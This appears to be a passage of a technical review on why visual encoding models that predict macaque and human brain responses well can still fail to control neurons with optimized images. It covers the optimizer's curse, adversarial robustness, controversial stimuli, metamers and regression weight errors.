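Searching a huge bank of photographs can still succeed, although this seems to imply otherwise.

In a simple example, a neuron's true responses t to photographs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each photograph gets a rough score s = t + e, where the error e is independent of t and follows the same bell curve. A photograph that scores 6 has an expected true response of 3, because error accounts for half the variance in the scores.

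A score of 6 could come from a true response of 6 and no error, but a true response of 6 is fantastically rare. A true response of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely, because it needs two fairly unusual events instead of one extreme one. In general,

E[t | s] = s × var(t) / (var(t) + var(e)) = 6 × 1/(1 + 1) = 3

About one photograph in 90,000 scores as high as 6, so a bank of 500,000 would contain five or six of them. On average, half of that score is luck, so an experimenter who expected a response of 6 from each photograph would measure a mean of about 3.

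But nobody has to use the raw score as the prediction. A calibrated model would have predicted s/2, which is 3 for this photograph, and 3 is correct on average. Individual photographs would still miss in either direction, typically by about 0.7. What calibration removes is the systematic disappointment. In symbols, a model is calibrated on the natural distribution if

E[f(x) | f̂(x) = v] = v

for photographs x drawn from that distribution. The experimenter picks a photograph by looking only at the predictions. If the photographs are independent draws, the fact that this one won reveals nothing about its true response beyond what its own prediction already conveyed. Its expected response is still v, whether it beat ten rivals or half a million.

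The raw score is unbiased in the sense that it is right on average across repeated estimates of the same photograph, whereas the calibrated prediction is unbiased across all the photographs that receive that prediction. The second sense matters to someone who knows the prediction but not the true response. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning" in a passage quoted in the discussion below *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

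Encoding models are much closer to the calibrated prediction than to the raw score. Researchers fit them by minimizing squared error, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average response given what the model can detect in the image. The penalty on large weights in ridge regression also pulls predictions toward the middle. Real models are only roughly calibrated, especially near the top of their range, where they have few training examples. Still, in the V4 results, an R² of 0.2 for the best of 500,000 photographs limits the average overprediction to 0.9 standard deviations of the neurons' responses, and it may be much smaller.

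### Why synthesis breaks the correction

The rule "halve the score" worked because true responses (t) and errors (e) vary equally among photographs. That balance may not hold for an image computed pixel by pixel. Gradient ascent follows the steepest increase in the prediction, whether that increase comes from t or e.

In the same example, a synthesized image also has a true response of 3, but the search has pushed its error up to 13. Its raw score is 16, which the model still halves, so it predicts 8. The best photograph's predicted and true responses are both 3. The experimenter therefore expects the synthesized image to win by 5, but the two tie. The numbers are invented, but Cowley and colleagues found this pattern in V4.

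The curse also accounts for both errors in IT. The search looked for changes with a large predicted on-target shift, which favors changes whose shift the model overestimates. It also rejected any change with a large predicted off-target shift, which favors changes whose side effects the model misses. The selected changes therefore have a smaller on-target shift and larger side effects than predicted.

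*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, argues that a decision may be good even when the estimate of its value is too high. That describes the V4 result fairly well. The synthesized images were no worse than the best photographs, so an experimenter would have lost nothing by using them, although the predicted gain was too high.

Choices suffer when the estimates for some options have larger errors than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents. One box is marked 50, and that estimate is off by at most a coin or so. The estimates on the other nine can be off by almost 20, and the highest is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so someone who picks the box marked 60 gets fewer coins than the box marked 50 holds. Similarly, predictions are fairly reliable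 for photographs but not for synthesized images, so someone who ranks the two together will tend to fill the list with synthesized images.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate toward a prior expectation, with more shrinkage for less reliable estimates. Researchers can use held-out recordings to determine how much shrinkage a model needs for photographs, but not for synthesized images, because the held-out images are also photographs. To learn how large the errors are for synthesized images, they have to show some to the animal.

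### Retraining on optimized stimuli

The experimenter can use those recordings to correct the forecast, and can also add them to the training data, refit the model and repeat the search. Cowley and colleagues suggest that training on images from outside the natural distribution might fix overconfidence, and give this as one reason for their active learning.

Recordings of optimized images can reveal errors that all 25 networks share. Active learning by disagreement misses these errors because the networks agree on the images that produce them. An optimized image is likely to exploit such an error, since averaging the networks' predictions does not remove errors they have in common. The error shows up when the neuron does not respond as predicted.

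However, there is little evidence that retraining reduces overprediction. Cowley and colleagues found that retraining improved predictions for ordinary photographs, but they did not report whether a retrained model overpredicted less on newly synthesized images, a comparison that would settle the question.

The team's main test is only weak evidence against retraining. The compact models overpredicted by a wide margin, even though the team had trained the ensemble on active-learning and gaudy images well before synthesizing the test images. But the compact models were trained only on the ensemble's predictions for 12 million photographs, so the ensemble's training on unusual images could affect them only indirectly. Nine of the team's later training sessions also included about 11,000 images that their models had selected or synthesized to produce strong responses, so the data for a proper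 test may already exist. That test would optimize images with the ensemble itself, before and after training it on those sessions, and compare the overprediction.

Even successful retraining may take many rounds, because each round corrects the model around the images that the last search found, and the next search will move to high predictions elsewhere. Each round requires another recording session, which has room for only a few thousand images. How quickly the errors run out depends on how much of the space of images the search can reach, which is a reason to keep naturalness constraints during retraining. The simulation by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that collecting more photographs instead has limited value. Their readout was trained on about as many images as anyone could hope to show a monkey in a lifetime of sessions, and its predictions were still far too high for the images it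 was used to design.

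## Two models that predict neurons equally well and control them unequally

Gaziv and colleagues built their IT model on an adversarially robust network, as did Willeke and Restivo in V4. Prediction accuracy alone gives little reason to choose one network over another. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* that hundreds of networks predict responses in high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of each other, despite large differences in architecture and training. To test whether the choice of network affects control, Prince's team fitted two encoding models to the same neurons, used each to make images, and compared how well the images controlled the neurons' responses.

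### Two versions of one network

The recordings came from two macaques, in parts of IT called face patches, where most neurons respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Both encoding models took their features from ResNet-50 and added a linear readout. The difference was in how the network had learned to name objects. One version had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, which adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average, over the training images, of

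max L(x + δ, y), for all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the classification error on image x with correct label y, and ε limits the size of the change to the image. Each training step searches for the change within that limit that most increases the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. This penalizes reliance on features that a tiny change can create or erase.

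The team fitted both readouts using responses to 800 photographs and tested them on other photographs from the same collection. At many recording sites, the two models explained nearly the same share of the variance. The team then chose the five most reliable sites in each monkey for the closed-loop test.

### Changing a photograph in steps

Most of the experiments described so far searched for the image with the highest predicted response. Prince and colleagues instead used feature accentuation, which changes a photograph until the predicted response reaches a chosen level. Starting from a photograph x₀, it produces a series of altered versions with

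f̂(xₖ) = vₖ, for k = 1, …, 11

where the levels v₁ to v₁₁ rise in regular steps. Some lie below the predicted response to the original photograph and some above it. With ten starting photographs, this gave 110 images for each site and model, or 1,100 per monkey. The team showed them to the same monkey the next day.

A series of steps is a more demanding test than a single extreme image because the model has to predict what would make the neuron fire slightly less as well as what would make it fire much more. Feature accentuation also uses no image generator, so the changes come from the encoding model alone. A generator keeps images realistic whichever encoding model guides the search, which can hide the mistakes of a poor one.

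Prince and colleagues measured control as the correlation between intended and measured responses. The table gives the average over the starting photographs, with the standard deviation across the five sites in parentheses.

| | Robust network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 (0.055) | 0.470 (0.116) |
| Second monkey | 0.711 (0.123) | 0.308 (0.189) |

The standard model had some control over the neurons, but much less than the robust one. Its lower correlations could arise in two ways. The responses may have gone up and down erratically as the intended level rose, or they may have risen steadily but by so little that noise obscured the trend. If a neuron's response rises in proportion to the intended level, then

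r² = S / (S + N)

where S is the variance that the images produce and N is the variance due to noise. With the same noise for both models, the correlations in the first monkey imply that S was about 9.6 times as large for the robust model's images. In the second monkey the ratio is about 9.8. Taking square roots, the standard model's images would have moved the neurons about a third as far in both monkeys. This is a rough calculation from average correlations, but it shows how large the difference is even on the charitable assumption that the standard model always pushed in the right direction.

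Robust training may help a model predict the direction of a change in neural response without correcting the predicted size. Correlations don't depend on scale, and the robust model of Gaziv and colleagues overpredicted the changes in inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

The two models also changed different features of the images. The robust model mostly strengthened connected outlines, such as face-like curves, while the standard model mostly altered textures that resembled hair or fur, according to a poster by the same team, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025). The team judged this by eye, but it suggests how two models could rely on different features and still predict equally well. Faces in photographs usually come with hair, so a readout can predict a face neuron's response partly from hair texture and lose very little accuracy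 on new photographs. But if someone adds hair texture without making the picture more face-like, the prediction rises and the neuron probably won't fire much more.

Because the two networks had the same architecture, the difference in control probably comes from their training. But with only ten sites, all in face patches and all chosen for reliability, the experiment could not show how widely the result holds.

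### Images on which the models disagree

The team also compared the models directly, using a method that Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced in 2020. A controversial stimulus is an image optimized to make two models disagree. For encoding models, the search can maximize

f̂_robust(x) − f̂_standard(x)

or the same difference with the sign reversed. The resulting images have a high predicted response under one model and a low one under the other. Two accurate models rarely disagree this much about a photograph, so ordinary test images provide little evidence about which is better. When they disagree this strongly, at least one has to be badly wrong, and recording the neuron's response can show which.

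Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the measured responses. Wang (2025), a member of the team, reports in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that images with a high prediction from the robust model and a low one from the standard model raised the neurons' firing, while images with the opposite predictions lowered it. Wang concludes that the two models share the features that predict responses to photographs, and that the features found only in the standard model are more often spurious.

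The second result is particularly informative because the standard model predicted strong firing for those images. The features that raised its prediction were too weak to offset the loss of the features that the robust model relied on, though they may still have had some effect.

The comparison may also have favored the robust model. A faint pattern can greatly change a standard network's output, while a robust network usually requires a visible change. If the controversial stimuli exploited this difference, their visible content served mostly to change the robust model's prediction. A neuron insensitive to faint patterns would then tend to respond as the robust model predicted, even if that model captured the neuron's preferences only roughly. This objection applies less to the accentuation experiment, which tested each model on images made with that model alone.

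*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) shows that robust networks can also be confidently wrong. The researchers made 1,008 controversial stimuli for pairs of robust image classifiers. They searched through an image generator so that the pictures contained recognizable objects. One classifier might confidently label a picture a lion while the other labeled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

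On the pictures made with a given classifier, its answers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. These rates don't show that the classifiers were guessing, because the two classifiers used for each picture always give opposite answers, which guarantees an average of 50%. The more informative result is that none of the four classifiers did noticeably better than the rest, although people largely agreed on the answers. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. For most pictures, people clearly favored one answer and a robust classifier confidently gave the opposite answer.

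Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures, so the design did not fix their scores at 50%. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. The study compared classifiers with people's choices rather than encoding models with neurons, but the result suggests that robust training removes some errors and leaves others that a search can find. A comparable experiment in IT would use two robust encoding models to make the controversial stimuli, which would also remove any advantage a robust model has over a standard one.

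### More networks and more monkeys

The team later extended the accentuation experiment to ten networks and five macaques (Wang, 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*). The recordings came from V3, V4 or the front part of IT, so the test no longer depended on face patches. The networks included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, and some networks had adversarial training. For every site, the team used the layer of each network that predicted best and chose target response levels ranging from below to above those that photographs had produced.

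All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to held-out photographs about equally well. But their accentuated images looked quite different, and only the robust ResNet and the robust vision transformer consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended. At the best sites, the correlation exceeded 0.8. The benefit of adversarial training therefore doesn't seem to be specific to ResNet-50, since transformers process images very differently.

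Prince, Wang, Fel, Jagadeesh and colleagues published the full study as a preprint in 2026. Reznik and colleagues cite it as showing that adversarially trained models control neurons better than non-robust ones. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that good prediction did not guarantee control in the preprint study. It also reports that models that controlled neurons poorly tended to add fine-grained patterns, which had less effect on the neurons, but that some of these models could still predict which images made with other models would work.

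The last finding suggests that a model that correctly predicts an image will be effective must capture much of the right information about the neuron. The model fails when a search uses its own gradient, because the search can then exploit its errors. Images made with a different model were not chosen this way, so the predictions for them are more reliable. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the way regression sets weights for features that vary little among photographs.

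This also suggests an easy precaution. Experimenters could make images with one model and discard those for which a second model predicts a weak response. The second model need not be good at making images itself. The precaution would become less effective if experimenters kept adjusting the images until they passed, because they would then be optimizing the images against both models.

### Testing models on each other's images

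Transfer tests provide some evidence about optimization without the slow process of showing images to monkeys. A transfer test measures how much an image change made with one model changes another model's prediction. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) did this with encoding models of the human brain in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*.

They used existing fMRI recordings from four people who had viewed photographs in the scanner. The models predicted responses in three regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted ridge regression readouts to features from 14 networks, all of which predicted the responses about equally well. They then measured each model's sensitivity,

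s = max |f̂(x + δ) − f̂(x)|, for all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 5

This limit lets each pixel typically change by about 1% of the brightness range, compared with the 4% average that Cowley and colleagues allowed in V4. In a pilot experiment, people could not detect noise of about 1%.

The models were very sensitive to such changes. In one example, adding barely visible noise to a photograph pushed the predicted response of the face region well outside its expected range. Shuffling the noise to destroy its pattern removed almost all of the effect. Models built on robust versions of ResNet-50 were much more stable.

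McNeal and Ratan Murty tested this only on models and did not measure brain responses to the altered images. It is reasonable to expect a face region to respond much the same to two photographs that a person can't tell apart, but they acknowledge that the effect of targeted noise on the brain is unknown.

The transfer test provides evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption. Changes that strongly affected one standard model had little effect on the others. If a change greatly raises model A's prediction but barely affects model B's, then either A is wrong or the many models that resemble B are, because the brain region has only one true response to the altered image. Since the sensitive directions of the 14 models barely overlap, most of the models must be wrong about many small changes, however the brain responds.

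The paper also reports that sensitivity separates the models better than accuracy does, because sensitivity varies more from model to model. But a measure can separate models clearly and still rank them wrongly, so this is useful only if less sensitive models better predict how the brain responds to altered images. The macaque results of Prince and colleagues support using sensitivity, at least for comparing a robust network with a standard one.

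Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. Changes made with one robust model transferred fairly well to other robust models, which McNeal and Ratan Murty take as a sign that these models share directions with the visual system. But all the robust models were versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, so they are likely to share mistakes too.

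In a further test, McNeal and Ratan Murty varied the size of the change until the predicted effect was the same for every model. The robust models required larger changes, which partly transferred to standard models and affected them more than random noise of the same size did. The changes were visible and made sense. Raising the predicted response of the face region made a picture more face-like, and raising that of the scene region turned people into parts of the background. This is encouraging, but only a recording can test whether a change that looks sensible to a researcher has the intended effect on the brain.

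### Changes that should make no difference

Accentuation and small-change tests measure what a model is sensitive to, while model metamers test what it is insensitive to. A metamer is an image that looks different from a photograph but produces nearly the same response in the model. If the model correctly predicts what a brain region is insensitive to, the two images should produce the same response in that region too.

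Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, used metamers for the broadest model comparison described here so far. They fitted 1,280 encoding models, one for each combination of 80 networks, eight people and two regions (V1 and the human counterpart of V4), and grouped the networks into 15 families by architecture. They then made 9,000 metamers, one per family for each of 600 combinations of a person, a region and a photograph. They started each metamer from noise and adjusted its pixels until the predictions of every network in the family nearly matched those for the photograph.

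To measure transfer, they took the squared difference between a model's predicted responses to the original and the metamer, and divided it by the average squared difference between its predictions for two unrelated photographs. A score of 0 means that the model predicts the same response to both images. A score of 1 means that its predictions differ as much as they typically do for two unrelated photographs.

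The average was 0.087 for the family used to make the metamer and 0.413 for other families. The search was designed to make the first figure low, but the second shows considerable disagreement between families. The square root of 0.413 is about 0.64, so a metamer that should have left the response unchanged moved other families' predictions by about 64% of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs.

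When Ono and colleagues tested the same metamers on models fitted to another person, the pattern of transfer between families was similar, with an average correlation of 0.87. The pattern therefore depends heavily on the networks, which were the same for everyone, and noise in one person's scan doesn't explain the disagreement.

How well a model's images transferred was also separate from how useful the model was for evaluating images made with other models. In one set of V4 tests, metamers made with the VGG family preserved other families' predictions relatively well, but VGG's own predictions changed more for metamers made with other families. The MobileNet family showed the reverse. This resembles the macaque finding that a model can be poor for generating images but useful for evaluating them.

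The metamers looked like noise, so the figures measure disagreement between the models far from the natural distribution. Metamers that had to look natural might transfer better. The 80 networks were also standard pretrained classifiers, so the study can't show whether robust training would reduce the disagreement. Like McNeal and Ratan Murty, Ono and colleagues compared the models' predictions only with each other, so when two families disagree about a metamer, at least one is wrong but the test can't identify which.

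### Accuracy and sparse readouts

One argument against robust networks is that they may predict the brain less accurately than standard ones. In an earlier abstract from the laboratory behind the 14-network study, McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) reported that adversarial training made encoding models more stable but less accurate on brain data (*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*). The 14-network study and Prince and colleagues both describe robust and standard models as similarly accurate. The strength of the training may matter, since the robust networks in the 14-network study ranged from very light to heavy adversarial training, but these reports don't establish how much accuracy is lost at each level.

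How much a small loss of accuracy on photographs would matter depends on how the experimenter uses the model. For choosing images from a bank of photographs, a slightly more accurate standard network could be the better choice. For changing images by gradient, the robust network's advantage in the macaque results is so large that the loss would be worth accepting.

Changing the readout may offer some of the same stability without the loss. Ridge regression tends to spread the prediction over thousands of small weights. A sparse readout uses only a few features and sets the other weights to zero. One common method, the lasso, replaces the ridge penalty with λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|. To see why this might help, suppose that an image change can shift every feature by up to ε in either direction. The largest possible change in the prediction is then

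ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

A readout with a single weight of 1 and a readout with 10,000 weights of 0.01 have the same sum of squares, so ridge regression penalizes them equally. If each feature can change by up to ε, the output of the first can change by at most ε and the output of the second by 100ε. Contributions too small to matter individually for a photograph can add up when a search pushes them all in the same direction. Real image changes can't move every feature independently, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

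In another test on models, McNeal and colleagues found that sparse readouts preserved accuracy and improved robustness by a median of up to 51%. For the macaque experiments, Wang reports that the team fitted both ridge and lasso readouts to the standard and robust networks, and that all of them predicted responses to held-out photographs about equally well. However, the reported differences in control are between the networks, not the readouts. Prince and colleagues list a comparison of ridge, lasso and other sparse readouts among the experiments still to be done. That comparison would show whether a sparse readout can give a standard network the control it lacked.

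## Why accurate prediction does not guarantee successful optimization

Prince and colleagues partly blame ridge regression for the gap between prediction and control. They argue that the method is flexible enough to predict well from a network even when some of the network's features don't match the neuron's. The 2026 abstract by Wang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, develops this idea mathematically. It treats the encoding model as a plain linear regression and relies mainly on the fact that the features of photographs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others.

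### Weights that photographs barely constrain

A linear encoding model's prediction is the weighted sum w·x, where x now stands for an image's features rather than its pixels. A search that can change the features freely moves them along w, the direction that raises the prediction fastest. If a feature hardly varies across photographs, an error in its weight therefore does little harm to predictions for photographs but can badly misdirect the search.

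Wrong weights are also most likely on exactly those features. If the features are uncorrelated and the experimenter fits the model to n images by ordinary least squares, the error in weight i has variance

Var(ŵᵢ) = σ² / (n vᵢ)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the neuron's responses and vᵢ is the variance of feature i across the images. Someone who wants to know how a car's fuel consumption depends on its speed will learn little from a hundred trips at almost the same speed. Fine-grained detail contributes little of the variance among photographs, so the regression has little information about how the neuron responds to it.

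Testing the model on held-out photographs doesn't expose the problem. The error in weight i adds to the squared prediction error by an expected amount equal to the variance of the weight error times the variance of the feature:

vᵢ × σ² / (n vᵢ) = σ² / n

The feature's variance cancels out. A wild estimate for a weak feature costs no more accuracy than a precise estimate for a strong one.

### An example with two features

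Suppose an image has just two features, with variances of 1 and 0.01 across photographs. The neuron responds only to the first, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression arrives at (1, 3). An error of 3 looks gross, yet it is typical if the experimenter shows 100 photographs and the noise variance is 9. The standard error of the second weight is then √(9 / (100 × 0.01)) = 3, compared with 0.3 for the first. (The example leaves the first weight exactly right to keep the arithmetic simple.)

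This model predicts responses to photographs very well. Its predictions have a variance of 1 + 3² × 0.01 = 1.09 and correlate with the true responses at 1/√1.09, or about 0.96.

If a search moves the features a total distance of 1, the step that most increases the model's prediction is (1, 3)/√10, or about (0.32, 0.95). The model predicts that the response will rise by √10, or about 3.16, but it actually rises by 0.32. Most of the step changes the second feature, which has no effect on the neuron, and moves it 9.5 standard deviations from where it started.

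If the learned weight were −3, the search would lower the second feature instead of raising it, and the model would again predict a rise of 3.16. Errors of either sign therefore lead to overprediction, which is how the optimizer's curse arises in a regression.

The outcome changes if the limit on the step takes natural variation into account. One can measure the change in each feature in standard deviations, so that the step δ has to satisfy

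δ₁²/1 + δ₂²/0.01 = 1

A change of 0.1 in the second feature now counts as much toward the limit as a change of 1 in the first. The best step within this limit is about (0.96, 0.03).

| Limit on the step | Step | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 in the features' own units | (0.32, 0.95) | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Length 1 in natural standard deviations | (0.96, 0.03) | 1.04 | 0.96 |

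The weights are the same in both rows, but the second step has a third of the first step's predicted effect and three times its actual effect. So a model with a badly wrong weight can still be used to control the neuron if the search is limited to directions in which photographs vary. Naturalness constraints such as blurring and image generators limit the search in a similar way, but less precisely.

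### What ridge regression changes

The learned weights above came from ordinary least squares, whereas most encoding models use ridge regression. With uncorrelated features, the ridge penalty multiplies each least-squares weight by

n vᵢ / (n vᵢ + λ)

It therefore shrinks the weights of weak features most, and these are the weights with the largest errors. In the example, n vᵢ is 100 for the first feature and 1 for the second. A λ of 9, which is close to the best value for prediction, changes the learned weights from (1, 3) to about (0.92, 0.3). A step of length 1 along these weights has a predicted effect of 0.97 and an actual effect of 0.95, an overestimate of only 0.02.

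Real encoding models use ridge regression, yet some still control neurons badly. One likely reason is that a network layer has thousands of features, so it can have many weak directions. Suppose the image has 50 weak features instead of one, each with the same variance of 0.01 and a typical weight error of 3 before shrinkage. The λ that predicts best is now about 19, which cuts each error to 0.15. Each error alone matters little, but the search follows all 50 at once, and their combined length is √50 × 0.15 = 1.06, more than the 0.84 that remains of the true weight. A step of length 1 then has a predicted effect of 1.35 but an actual effect of 0.62, even though predictions for photographs correlate with the true responses at 0.99.

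A heavier penalty would give better steps. With λ = 100, the actual effect rises to 0.92, and as λ grows further, the direction of the weights approaches that of the step limited by natural variation. But in this example, an experimenter who chose λ in the usual way, by squared error on held-out photographs, would reject λ = 100 because the model's predictions for photographs would be about half the right size.

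The simple formulas assume that the features are uncorrelated in the sample, which can't be true when a layer has more features than the experimenter has images. Wang's team handles this more realistic case with random matrix theory, the mathematics of large arrays of noisy numbers. They use the number of images, the number of features and the noisiness of the neuron to predict which combinations of features will have the least reliable weights, and therefore when control will fail.

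### Poor generators that are good judges

The account also helps explain why, in the macaque experiments, some models that made poor stimuli could still predict which of another model's stimuli would work. The two-feature model with weights (1, 3) behaves the same way.

Suppose a second model has learned nearly correct weights, and an experimenter uses it to make three images. The table shows how much each image's features changed from the starting photograph and the effect the flawed model predicts. The last row is the image that the flawed model itself produces.

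| Image | Change in features | Flawed model's prediction | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's first image | (1, 0.1) | 1.30 | 1 |
| Second model's second image | (2, −0.1) | 1.70 | 2 |
| Second model's third image | (3, 0.05) | 3.15 | 3 |
| Flawed model's own image | (0.32, 0.95) | 3.16 | 0.32 |

The flawed model ranks the second model's images correctly. In those images the weak feature changes by no more than its natural standard deviation of 0.1, so the wrong weight can shift the prediction by at most 0.3. But the flawed model rates its own image slightly above the best of the three, although the neuron responds to it only about a tenth as strongly.

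The ranking could be wrong if the second model had errors similar to the first's. Two models of the same neuron are often fitted to the same recordings, and noise in those recordings will shift their weights in the same direction wherever their features overlap. A second model fitted to separate recordings would be a more independent check.

Robust image classifiers show a similar pattern with human judgments. The four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to make controversial stimuli matched people's choices only about half the time on the pictures that targeted them. On pictures that targeted other classifiers, they matched 64.6% to 72.0% of choices. The design accounts for some of this difference, but it did not force every classifier down to 50%. In a simulation where people chose according to one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the pictures that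 targeted it.

Fine-grained patterns can't easily explain this case, because the search worked through an image generator and the classifiers disagreed about visible objects. A model can therefore be better at judging images than at generating them for reasons other than weak features. This seems to require only that the search finds errors specific to the model it searches. But even when judging images, the classifiers predicted people's choices much less well than the majority choice of other people did, so checking with an independent model would catch only some of the errors.

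### Limits of the regression account

Wang and colleagues have so far presented the account only in a conference abstract, which reports no numbers and doesn't establish how much of the failure of control in macaques comes from unreliable weights.

A simulation by Gaziv and colleagues comes closest to testing this account. In it, errors in the readout alone greatly reduced the precision of control. An analysis by Ren and Bashivan is also consistent with the account. They fitted a second set of readouts to the V4 responses to synthetic images from the 2019 experiment. These readouts predicted responses to other synthetic images better than readouts fitted to naturalistic images did, but they failed almost completely on the naturalistic images. The network's features were therefore sufficient to predict responses to either kind of image fairly well, but the readout weights did not transfer.

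One would expect this if the two sets of images vary in different directions. It could also happen if the neuron's response is not a linear function of the features, so that each set of weights is only an approximation for one kind of image. Fitting a single readout to both kinds would help distinguish these explanations. If one set of weights worked for both, the lack of variety in the naturalistic images would be the more likely cause.

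The example also lets the search change features directly, whereas a real search changes pixels, which the network converts into features. In a standard network, a tiny change in the pixels can move the features far in directions along which photographs hardly vary. Adversarial training makes this harder, which could explain why robust networks control neurons better with the same kind of regression. This explanation is a plausible extension of the account, but the abstract does not derive it.

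The macaque experiments complicate the simplest version of this explanation. Wang reports that the team reduced the features of both networks by principal component analysis before fitting the readouts. This technique keeps the combinations of features that vary most and discards the rest, so it should have removed many of the weakest directions. Stimuli optimized with the standard network still controlled the neurons poorly. Either enough weak directions remained to cause the problem, or the problem comes partly from how the network computes features from pixels.

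The account also assumes that the neuron's true tuning lies mostly within natural variation, which in the example means that the neuron ignores the second feature. If its true weights were (1, 3), the unconstrained step would raise the response by 3.16, and the step limited by natural variation would raise it by only 1.04. Photographs would do little to distinguish this neuron from one that ignores the second feature, because the two neurons' responses would correlate at 0.96. The assumption seems reasonable for fine-grained patterns, since the macaque team found that these had less effect on neurons. It may be wrong for other rare combinations of features, in which case a constrained search would miss the best stimulus.

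Finally, a linear neuron has no maximum firing rate, unlike a real one. If the synthesized images in the V4 study by Cowley and colleagues failed to beat the best photographs because those photographs already drove the neurons to their maximum rate, unreliable weights do not explain the result.

### Photographs that differ from the training set

Encoding models also lose accuracy on unoptimized images. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, using recordings from 640 electrodes, most of them in IT, in seven macaques. The monkeys viewed 8,233 different photographs of objects, people and animals over 109 sessions.

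For each session, the team ranked the photographs by contrast, hue, saturation, brightness or color temperature (how warm or cool the colors look). They fitted ridge readouts to the lower three quarters and tested them on the top quarter. For comparison, they also fitted and tested readouts on a random split of the same proportions. They repeated this with features from eight networks.

The accuracy measure was the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses, corrected for noise. On the top quarter, it fell to between 20% and 66% of its value on the random split. It fell least for photographs with high color temperature and features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and most for highly saturated photographs and features from a vision transformer. The unsquared correlation, which is less sensitive, fell to between about 45% and 81% of its value on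 the random split. Holding out the lowest quarter instead of the highest also reduced the accuracy of all eight networks.

The test may exaggerate the loss a little. Photographs from one end of a ranking may evoke a narrower range of responses than a random quarter does, which lowers the correlation even if the model's errors stay the same size. Still, the loss is strikingly large for a change in color or contrast among ordinary photographs. The natural distribution for an encoding model is evidently much narrower than the range of images a person would call natural.

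The two-feature example can reproduce a loss of this size. Suppose the second feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1 in a new set of photographs. The squared correlation then falls from 0.92 to 0.31, about a third of its former value. Madan and colleagues found the same ratio, 0.33, when they used ResNet-18 features on photographs with high hue values.

Errors on shifted photographs differ from errors on optimized stimuli. If the second feature is above its average in some of the new photographs and below it in others, the model overpredicts about as often as it underpredicts, and the average error is near zero. A search, however, selects changes for which the error raises the prediction. An ordinary shift can also produce a consistent bias, for example if the second feature is 0.5 higher in every new photograph, but nothing pushes that bias toward overprediction. Errors on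 shifted photographs can therefore show that a model's weights are unreliable, but they will usually be smaller than the model's errors on stimuli optimized with it.

### Distance as a warning sign

Madan's team also looked for a way to anticipate the loss of accuracy from the images alone, before any recording. They represented each photograph by its features in a late layer of ResNet-18, and measured the distance between two photographs with feature vectors u and v as

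d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is the cosine distance, which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. They measured the distance from each test photograph to its closest training photograph and averaged these distances over the test set.

To check the measure, they picked a photograph at random in each session and sorted the others by their distance from it. They trained on most of the nearest 80% and kept the rest of those for an ordinary test. Two harder test sets came from photographs between the 90th and 95th percentiles of distance and from those beyond the 95th. Accuracy was lower on the nearer of these two sets than on the ordinary test, and lower still on the farther one. Across sessions, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.49. It was −0.45 for the splits by color and contrast, where the team held out photographs from the top, bottom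 or middle of each ranking. Two more elaborate measures of the difference between test and training sets tracked accuracy less closely.

A rank correlation of −0.49 leaves most of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and some of that unexplained variation probably comes from differences between monkeys and recording sites. The correlation is strong enough to justify a warning that a whole set of images is risky, but not to decide how far to trust the prediction for one image.

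*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) found a similar pattern in an unrelated field. It tested transformers on program synthesis, where a model has to write a program that meets a specification. Among problems outside the main training distribution, those the models solved were closer on average to their training data than those they failed. Within the training distribution, distance made almost no difference. So distance seems to help predict failure mainly for inputs outside the training distribution.

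The cosine measure has two weaknesses for optimized stimuli. It ignores the length of the feature vector, so an image with the same features as a photograph at three times the strength would have a distance of zero from that photograph. It also gives no extra weight to directions in which photographs hardly vary. In the two-feature example, the good and bad steps have nearly the same ordinary length (0.96 and 1), but measured in natural standard deviations their lengths are 1 and 9.5. A distance that accounts for natural variation should therefore give a better warning for optimized stimuli.

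Distance may become a less reliable warning if the search uses it as a limit. Madan's correlations come from photographs that no one had chosen for their high predictions. A search with a distance limit will look for high predictions among all the images within that limit, and some of those predictions will be errors that the distance measure does not detect. The divergence penalties that AI developers apply when they optimize language models carry the same risk. A distance limit can still help a lot, as the second row of the first table suggests, but the experimenter would need to check the resulting images by some other means.

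### More data and larger models

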